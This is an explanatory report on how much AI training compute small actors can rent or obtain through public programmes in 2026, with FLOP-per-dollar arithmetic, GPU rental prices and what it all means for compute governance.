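# How much AI compute small actors can obtain, and whether crypto-mining infrastructure can be used for AI training

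## Training compute, mining and small actors: the terms and units

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. For the leading systems, it grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues. Most of that arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips in data centres owned by a handful of large companies. Compute governance means governing AI by controlling this hardware or using information about it. It assumes that training a powerful model takes more hardware than most people can obtain and more than anyone can easily hide.

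How far does the assumption hold for a person or group without a hyperscale data centre, a warehouse-sized facility like those Amazon, Google and Microsoft run? They can rent chips, buy them, pool them with others, or try to convert machines that once mined cryptocurrency. Prices and engineering determine how much compute they can get in these ways. Whether that amount matters for governance depends on what it can produce.

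### Why compute looks governable

The post by Heim and colleagues summarises a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors, which names four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or government can withhold a physical chip from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a file. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and operations. Some laws already use a compute threshold, an amount of training arithmetic above which legal duties apply. Finally, few companies supply compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, the Dutch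 company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make most of the fast memory.

The first two properties weaken as the scale falls, because a few hundred chips do not stand out among millions. Heim and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing out of governance regimes. They also concede that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, which makes that capability harder to detect and to withhold. They argue that a few large developers will still have the most capable models for as long as more compute keeps producing better ones. This supports rules aimed at the frontier, but it does little where the danger lies in a fixed level of capability or in a specialised model that never needed much compute. Their own example of such a model is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better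 than humans can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Exclusion is also incomplete at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

### Operations, speed and hours

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of the hardware. The two terms look alike, and people often confuse them.

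Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists a specified speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for the H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That speed is for 8-bit numbers. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which remain common in smaller training runs.

These are also speeds on paper. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and utilisation is the share of the theoretical speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% for a large Microsoft site in Atlanta. A GPU-hour, the usual unit of rental, is one GPU in use for one hour. At 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, one H100-hour therefore delivers

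10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Two other properties determine whether a set of chips can train a given model. The first is GPU memory, the fast memory on the card. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model fill 20 gigabytes. Training needs several times that, because the card must also store a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end gaming card typically has 24.

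A developer can split a model that is too large for one card across several, but training speed then depends on the interconnect, the links between chips or machines. Links inside a modern AI server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. A typical household uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at this rate, machines training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would need eight days to exchange one update using the simplest method. Decentralised training, in which machines with different owners train one model over the internet, therefore depends on methods that reduce the amount of data exchanged.

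FLOP/s can be a misleading measure of capacity for running models, because memory and interconnect also matter a great deal. Li (2026) reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is based on a theoretical index. When Epoch AI checked the index on a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the calculated throughput, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

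### From model size to training compute

A simple rule links the size of a language model to the cost of training it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, computing the model's prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

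Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 110 H100-hours on the conversion above. A server with eight H100s would finish in about 14 hours. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, 500 times as much. Compute rises faster than model size because developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so a model eight times larger takes about 64 times the compute.

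The rule is an approximation for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. The rule also covers only one successful run, not the work that came before it. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its research compute for research and experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

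Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and it accounts for the large totals above. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. By the same rule, fine-tuning a 10-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six H100-hours, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download. Because the resulting model also benefits from someone else's pre-training, the compute its last developer used is a poor measure of its capabilities.

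Inference means running a finished model. It skips the backward step and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, though memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that developers use to improve reasoning, combines inference with training updates. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Writing the attempts is inference, and Epoch AI points out that it can occupy the chips for longer than the update does.

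### The largest runs and the world's stock of chips

One yardstick for a small actor's compute is the largest training run on record, that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts that run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 460 million H100-hours at the rate above.

The true record is probably higher by now. Developers publish little about their training runs, and when they publish too little to calculate the compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In November 2026 it put the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. With 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, a site of that size could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, about fifteen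 times the Grok 4 figure. This estimate of capacity is not evidence that anyone has made such a run.

Counts of models are also rough at the small end, where small actors work and the data are least complete. Epoch AI counts only notable models when it projects how many will exceed a given amount of training compute, and it warns that at 10²³ FLOP the number of published models could easily be four times higher.

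The other yardstick is the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. To obtain it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Estimates for the end of 2025 differ mainly in what they include:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents |
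|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 15.7 million |
| Stanford HAI (2026), in its annual AI Index | 17.1 million |
| Epoch AI, chips sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Epoch AI, chips in operation at the end of 2025 | about 16 million |

The last two rows differ because of an assumption that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found up to mid-2026, the 20 million would become roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. This extrapolation rests on estimates with error margins of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

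Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Use is somewhat less concentrated than ownership. The median estimates for the five leading AI developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, well under half of what was running. The rest serves everyone else, including cloud customers, some of them small actors. The count covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers, so it excludes gaming cards. Miners were among the most eager buyers of those cards for years.

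### Proof of work and mining hardware

A cryptocurrency needs a way to agree on which transactions are valid without a central bank, and Bitcoin uses a method called proof of work. A machine gathers recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the whole through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. If the result falls below a target, the block is valid and the machine's owner earns new coins and fees. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again. This process is called mining. There is no shortcut, so a machine's chance of winning depends on how many guesses it makes per second, but anyone can check the winning answer with a single calculation. The software adjusts the target so that blocks arrive at a steady rate however many machines join.

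Miners have used two main kinds of hardware, ASICs and GPUs. A mining ASIC is a chip built to compute only one puzzle. Bitcoin ASICs compute one hash function on whole numbers and have no circuits for the decimal arithmetic that AI uses. GPUs were used to mine Ethereum, long the second-largest cryptocurrency. Its puzzle required repeatedly fetching data from a file of several gigabytes, which suited GPUs with fast memory. In September 2022 Ethereum gave up proof of work, a change known as the Merge, and its miners had to find other uses for their GPUs or sell them.

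Large sums quoted in discussions of mining and AI often combine the value of the machines with that of the sites. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's infrastructure at about $30 billion and notes that this would pay for an AI data centre of roughly a gigawatt. The estimate starts from figures that the mining company IREN gave investors in 2024: $18.90 of ASICs for each trillion guesses per second, and $750,000 of buildings and electrical equipment for each megawatt. By those figures, ASICs make up more than 60% of the $30 billion. A buyer could use the remainder, about $11 billion of sites and power connections, for AI, but would have to buy the AI chips separately.

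### Four tiers of small actor

A small actor is a person, research group, small firm or other non-state group with a compute budget from about $10,000 to $10 million. Because these budgets vary a thousandfold, it helps to divide small actors into four tiers. Nvidia's H100 GPU cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. At that price, the smallest budget could not buy one, and the largest could buy roughly 290.

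| Tier | Compute budget | Examples | H100s at the release price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | about $10,000 | hobbyist, graduate student | none |
| Research group or start-up | $100,000 to $1 million | university laboratory, young company | 2 to 29 |
| Funded small firm or organised group | about $10 million | company with investors, well-financed private group | about 290 |
| Pooled network | no single budget | volunteers or paid contributors who link their machines | depends on who joins |

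The figures in the last column are too high, because they leave out the cost of servers, networking, buildings and electricity. Even so, 290 chips are less than 1/50,000 of the stock in operation at the end of 2025. If they ran continuously for 100 days, they would perform about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly 1/670 of the Grok 4 estimate and more than seven times the upper bound for AlphaFold 2.

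Most small actors don't need to buy chips, because they can rent them. Even the largest developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers. The price of a GPU-hour is therefore a better guide to how much compute a budget can obtain than the price of a chip.

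## Evidence from prices: how much compute a budget can rent

Three kinds of company rent out GPUs. Hyperscale clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer them alongside storage, databases and other services. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out GPUs as their main business. GPU marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners, from data-centre operators to people with a few gaming cards, rent out their machines through one website.

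The rental terms matter as much as the seller. An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. An interruptible or "spot" rental usually costs less, but the seller can take the machine back at short notice, so a training job has to save its progress often and be ready to restart elsewhere. A reservation commits the customer to a set number of GPUs for a fixed period, which can be a day or five years.

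Small actors mostly rent on short contracts, while most of the hardware goes to customers on longer ones. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also brokers some rentals, divides the market by contract length. Rentals of under three months are often capacity that sellers have left over. AI start-ups and smaller laboratories typically sign for one to three years. The leading AI laboratories sign for four or five years, in blocks that can equal 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Most large neoclouds prefer to rent for at least a year.

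### Prices in late 2026

The table lists on-demand prices per GPU-hour from two neoclouds and two marketplaces. The Lambda prices come from Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* as of October 2026 and are for GPUs in eight-GPU machines. The Nebius prices took effect on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The marketplace prices come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected listings from RunPod and Vast.ai on 14 November.

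| GPU | Memory | Lambda | Nebius | Marketplaces, lowest | Marketplaces, typical | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (consumer) | 24 GB | – | – | $0.10 | $0.20 | 30 |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | – | – | $0.40 | $0.67 | 39 |
| A100 | 40 GB | $1.99 | – | $0.38 | $0.80 | 11 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.99 | $4.50 | $2.14 | $2.84 | 4 |
| H200 | 140 GB | – | $5.40 | $1.98 | $4.61 | 13 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $6.69 | $8.50 | $5.98 | $11.26 | 9 |

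Marketplaces are much cheaper for old and consumer cards, but the typical B200 there cost more than at either neocloud. The price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed the RTX 4090, the consumer card between the two in the table, at about $0.47 in early December when rented as part of an eight-card machine.

The lowest listing on such sites is a poor guide to what a customer will pay. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, showed an H100 at $0.158 an hour in September 2026, less than a tenth of what most sellers asked. Such a price may be for a single interruptible card or a machine with a poor connection, or it may be an error. Dividing a budget by that price would give many times the compute a small actor could get.

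Careful price measures also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index covers only neoclouds, gives more weight to large rentals and reduces the influence of unusual prices. The median comes from 36 on-demand rates advertised by 34 providers, whether or not anyone paid them. The two figures also cover different periods. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, so the $0.79 gap is not a discount that a customer could expect to negotiate.

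Prices also vary with contract length. SemiAnalysis put the spot price of an H100 at $2.82 in March 2026, when its index of one-year contracts was at $2.35. A small actor that cannot commit to a year pays the higher price. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the more general point in its *Charts of the Week* that the price depends on how much compute a customer wants, for how long and when.

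### The rise in rents during 2026

The rental price of an H100 fell for most of the chip's life. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that the first rentals cost about $4.70 an hour and prices then rose above $8, as start-ups rushed to train their own models, before collapsing to about $2. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Most observers then expected older chips to keep getting cheaper as newer ones arrived, which would have given small actors more compute for the same money every year.

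The price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this to higher demand for inference from the use of AI agents and open-weight models, and to a jump in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans. Prices kept rising into the autumn, and in October Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50.

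Short-term prices were more uneven. The index of Ornn, a start-up that tracks GPU prices and brokers rentals, shows how quickly they can move. In mid-April the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, cost $4.08 an hour to rent, 48% more than 60 days earlier. Tunguz also reported that the B200 reached $4.95 on Ornn's index soon afterwards, up from $2.31 in early March. In May Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cited Ornn data showing that H100 rents had risen 63% within a month.

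How much rents rose over the whole year is less clear, because Asianet Newsable and the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), give different percentages when reporting on the same a16z post. The post is based on Ornn's data.

| GPU | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
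| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | higher, no figure | 9% |

Asianet Newsable reports that a16z also compared rents with what they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher. Those are the lowest and highest figures in the iXBT account, so iXBT may have mistaken this gap for the rise since January. That wouldn't fully explain the discrepancy, though. If those hypothetical rents start at January's level and then fall, the gap should be larger than the rise for every chip, but it is smaller for the H200 and B200.

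Data from Silicon Data, a competitor of Ornn, fit either percentage for the H100. They show its price rising from just under $2 an hour in January to between $2 and $3, according to another iXBT article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The same data show the B200 rising from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 later in the year, a much smaller rise than in Ornn's data. The two companies evidently measure different things. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* describes Ornn's index as built from completed trades, whereas Silicon Data combines about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. a16z's crypto fund also has a commercial interest in Ornn, because it led the company's first funding round.

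The sources also disagree about the start of the year. In iXBT's account of Ornn's data, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and recovered from April. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contract prices rose during those months. Contract and short-term prices may have diverged for a while. By autumn every measure was above its January level, so prices clearly rose, though by an uncertain amount.

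Rental prices have risen for older chips too, so small actors cannot count on renting them cheaply. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and that the large laboratories keep their old clusters when contracts expire. CoreWeave has rented out some A100s, a chip from 2020, until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. One reason older chips stay in use is that many older data halls can supply only about 20 kilowatts to a rack, while Nvidia's newest racks draw 120 to 140. An operator would have to rebuild such a hall to replace its A100s with those racks.

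### From dollars to FLOP

With the H100's exact 16-bit speed, 989 teraFLOP/s, and 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour delivers

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The 40% is an assumption for a well-run job on closely linked machines, somewhat more optimistic than Epoch AI's 30%. Dividing by the two October prices gives

1.42 × 10¹⁸ ÷ $2.74 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar,
1.42 × 10¹⁸ ÷ $3.53 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

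The next table applies this range to each tier of small actor. The last column converts the result into the size of model it could train, assuming the model uses all its parameters on every token and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the 1-billion-parameter example in the previous section.

| Tier | Budget | H100-hours | Training compute | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
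| Individual | $10,000 | 2,800 to 3,600 | 4.0–5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 6 billion parameters |
| Research group or start-up, lower end | $100,000 | 28,000 to 36,000 | 4.0–5.2 × 10²² FLOP | about 20 billion |
| Research group or start-up, upper end | $1 million | 280,000 to 365,000 | 4.0–5.2 × 10²³ FLOP | about 60 billion |
| Funded small firm or organised group | $10 million | 2.8 to 3.6 million | 4.0–5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 200 billion |

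At these rates, the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model, would cost between $115,000 and $149,000. A budget of $10 million would rent about a hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Renting 10²⁵ FLOP, the best-known legal threshold, would cost roughly $19 million to $25 million.

Renting also lets an actor use more chips at once for a limited time. The same $10 million that buys at most 290 H100s rents about 1,200 of them for 100 days at the median advertised rate. A buyer keeps its chips after the 100 days, but renting is far better for a single large training run.

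A pooled network has no budget to put in the table, but marketplace rates give its hardware a value. Renting a thousand RTX 5090s for 100 days would cost about $1.6 million, so volunteers who contributed that many for that long would in effect be donating that much.

All these figures are proportional to utilisation and inversely proportional to price. The following table shows how much they can vary, using Lambda's rate for a small cluster as the high-price case.

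| Price of an H100-hour | 20% utilisation | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transaction index) | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| $3.53 (median advertised rate) | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| $6.16 (Lambda, 16-GPU cluster) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The best case yields four and a half times as much compute as the worst, so $1 million could buy between 1.2 × 10²³ and 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A team with little experience of large runs is more likely to get the results on the left of the table, so engineering skill can be worth as much as a large discount. Training with 8-bit numbers could in principle nearly double every entry, though it is harder to do without making the model worse.

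How much compute a dollar buys also depends on the chip. At Lambda's prices for an eight-GPU machine and the same 40% utilization, a dollar buys about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory ($2.79 per GPU-hour), 3.6 × 10¹⁷ on an H100 and 4.8 × 10¹⁷ on a B200. The B200 is the newest of the three and costs the most per hour, but it provides three times as much compute per dollar as the A100.

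Consumer cards could deliver nearly as much compute per dollar as H100s. The RTX 5090 has a theoretical speed of about 210 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit mode that training normally uses. At the typical marketplace rate of $0.67 an hour and 40% utilization, it would deliver about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, compared with 5.0 × 10¹⁷ for a marketplace H100. But 40% is optimistic for cards with 32 gigabytes of memory and no fast links between them, and many useful models do not fit on one card.

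### Costs outside the final run

The budget table assumes that every dollar goes into one successful run, but no real project works that way. Before the final run, a team tests settings on smaller models. During the final run, machines fail, and the work since the last saved copy is lost. Sometimes training becomes unstable, and the team has to return to an earlier saved copy or start again. The final run may easily account for less than half of the compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, although a small team that copies a published recipe can manage with fewer experiments.

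Staff and data also use up part of the budget. One experienced engineer's salary can take a large part of a research group's $100,000 budget, but only a very small part of a $10 million one. Data costs vary even more. Large collections of web text are free to download, but expert-written examples are expensive, and a specialised model may need many of them.

A simple product captures all this:

compute in the final run = budget × share spent on compute × share of that compute in the final run × FLOP per dollar.

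If a group with $1 million spends 70% of it on GPUs and uses half of its GPU time for the final run, that run gets $350,000 worth of compute. At the October rates, that is 1.4 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the figure in the budget table. The two shares are assumptions, and a group with free labour, such as a university laboratory with doctoral students, would have more money left for GPUs.

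### Single machines and clusters

Most advertised rates are for single GPUs or single machines, which hold up to eight. Anything in the upper half of the budget table needs many machines that exchange data constantly, and this setup costs more per GPU. At Lambda, an H100 costs $3.99 an hour in one eight-GPU machine and $6.16 in a cluster of 16 GPUs, a premium of 54%. The price falls to $5.54 in a cluster of 256. The premium is mainly for InfiniBand, a very fast networking technology that links the machines, and for having all the machines at the same time.

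Clusters also have a minimum term. Lambda rents them for two weeks or more, so the smallest one costs

16 GPUs × 336 hours × $6.16 ≈ $33,000.

This is more than three times an individual's whole budget. Renting 64 H100s for two weeks costs about $126,000, and renting 256 costs about $477,000. At Lambda, a hobbyist with $10,000 is limited to a single machine, which they could run for about 13 days to perform about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

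On paper, a customer can rent well over a thousand GPUs without a long contract. AWS offers GPU reservations called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, one block can contain up to 64 machines, and one organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any date. With eight H100s in each machine, that is 512 GPUs in a block and 2,048 in all. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a block lasts from one day to 182 days, and the customer can book it up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel it. AWS places the machines of one block close together on a fast network but does not promise this for separate blocks, so 512 GPUs is the safer figure for one training run.

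A customer that held a full block for the maximum term would use 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough to perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $7.9 million at the median advertised rate and $12.4 million at Lambda's rate for 256 GPUs. Even the richest small actor would run out of money at about that point, so these limits would hardly constrain it.

Neoclouds advertise clusters of similar sizes. Lambda lists clusters from 16 to more than 2,000 GPUs, and Together AI's *Together GPU Clusters* offers reservations for 8 to more than 4,000, all with InfiniBand. Together AI's *Announcing General Availability of Together Instant Clusters* (September 2025) promised hundreds of linked GPUs through self-service software, without the support tickets and contract steps that such orders used to require.

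However, clusters advertised as "self-service" may still require contact with the provider. When Lambda launched its clusters in 2024, it said customers could rent up to 512 GPUs with "no humans in the loop". In October 2026 it still described them as "self-serve supercomputers", but its price list showed "Talk to our team" beside every cluster. Only single machines remained available to anyone within minutes, on a first-come, first-served basis.

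Clouds also commonly set quotas on the number of GPUs each account can start on demand, and a customer has to apply for more. Two customers who see the same hourly price may therefore be able to start very different numbers of GPUs that day. AWS says that machines in a Capacity Block do not count towards its on-demand limits.

### Availability

In early 2026 most of these offers were hard to take up. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers who had some would not give it up. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing available. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single machines, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. On AWS, people competed to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s. SemiAnalysis sells market data and brokers rentals,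 so it benefits when GPUs seem scarce, but it had also tried to find GPUs itself.

Later evidence supports this. In August CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of capacity and only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to Tom's Hardware, so most of what it was going to build already had a customer. In November Newcomer described start-ups struggling to compete with the industry's largest companies for compute. This has created a business for brokers such as Ornn, which find short contracts for start-ups willing to pay.

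Failed requests to rent GPUs are rarely recorded, but there is one from China, where H100s can be rented despite American export controls. In September the top of the usual range for an eight-GPU H100 server in the region around Shanghai was 85,000 yuan a month, or 14.76 yuan (roughly $2) per GPU-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reported that one customer wanted H100 servers for three months and had a budget of 100,000 yuan a month for each, 18% more than that, but nobody could supply them. Consumer hardware was not a sure alternative, since servers with RTX 5090s had sold out the week before the 85,000-yuan quotation.

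A list price would not have shown any of this. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand providers usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, while the share of their GPUs in use changes from day to day. The advertised price may therefore be the same when no GPUs are available as when half are idle. Indices of completed rentals have a different limitation, since they omit customers who offered a good price but couldn't get a GPU.

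Few GPUs may be available at the price a marketplace lists. On 14 November overfeed.news counted four offers for the standard data-centre version of the H100. Even if each offer were for a whole machine with eight GPUs, the total would be only 32. Spending the budget table's $10 million over 100 days would require about 1,200.

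## Evidence from public programmes and criminal cases: compute obtained below the market price

Some small actors get GPU time for less than the market price, or for nothing. Governments provide it to researchers and young companies, cloud providers give credits to attract start-ups, and criminals steal it. The rules of the public programmes are the strongest evidence here, because most state how many GPU-hours one applicant can receive.

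### Government programmes

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses the term "public compute" for any scheme in which government money gives particular groups access to computing. The government can own the machines or help users pay for a commercial cloud. The table covers the main schemes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India.

| Programme | Hardware | Price | Who can apply |
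|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), US | about as fast as 5,000 H100s (August 2025) | free | researchers, educators, students and some small businesses at US institutions |
| AI Research Resource (AIRR), UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, 1,024 Intel GPUs and an unpublished number of AMD MI355Xs | free, but firms must cover other project costs on some routes | universities, public researchers, small and medium-sized firms |
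| EuroHPC, EU | 30,324 GPUs (January 2026), with 27,104 more planned | free for researchers and small AI firms | applicants in the EU and associated countries |
| IndiaAI Mission | about 38,000 GPUs (late 2025) | about ₹65 per GPU-hour | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

The American figure is an estimate from *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). NAIRR began in 2024 as a pilot that combined government supercomputers with computing donated by companies. It has supported more than 800 projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which is now setting up a permanent centre to run it. If all 800 had run at once, each would have had about six H100s.

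The count for Britain's two older machines comes from the government's guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. In August 2026 the University of Cambridge opened a third machine, Zenith, to its first users. Zenith cost £36 million ($48 million), according to BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026).

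EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments. Its "AI factories" are sites that offer AI users time on these machines and technical help. The GPU count from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) is higher than what AI companies can use, because researchers in other sciences use the same machines. Industrial AI users can have at most 30% of the access time that EuroHPC controls, according to ADR Association (2025).

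India mostly pays private data centres to rent GPUs to approved users at a discount. The government's price of ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) per GPU-hour is an average over many kinds of chip, so it is not comparable with the price of an H100-hour.

### What one applicant can get

The next table shows the most compute that a single project can receive through several routes. It converts GPU-hours into FLOP at the previous section's rate for an H100 (1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour at 40% utilisation) and into dollars at the two October prices, $2.74 and $3.53. The European limits come from EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). The two largest British limits come from the government's *AI open access call* and the *Procurement* page of Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in British AI start-ups.

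| Route | GPU-hours | Training compute | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | $14,000 to $18,000 |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | $55,000 to $71,000 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² | $137,000 to $177,000 |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million to $3.5 million |
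| AIRR open access call | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | $3.8 million to $4.9 million |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | $6.6 million to $8.5 million |

Rapid Access, the British route for small and medium-sized companies, is a reasonable example of an ordinary award:

20,000 GPU-hours × 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The award provides a little under half the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, enough to train a model of about 15 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The company has three months to use it, which is equivalent to running nine GPUs continuously for that period.

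EuroHPC's machines include A100s, an older GPU about a third as fast as the H100, so the same 2.4 million hours on A100s would give only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

NAIRR is hard to fit into the table because its offers vary by donor. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide, recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or A100s. But according to NSF's announcement, the cloud company Voltage Park donated a total of one million H100-hours when it joined the pilot, an amount that a single British start-up can apply for.

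### How hard the awards are to win

Small awards are quick and fairly easy to get. EuroHPC handles Playground requests first come, first served, without a competition, and can grant access within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). NAIRR has a similar route for small projects and decides within two weeks, according to NAIRR Pilot (2025). Both routes require applicants to belong to a company or an institution. A graduate student can apply through a university, but a hobbyist outside India has almost nowhere to apply.

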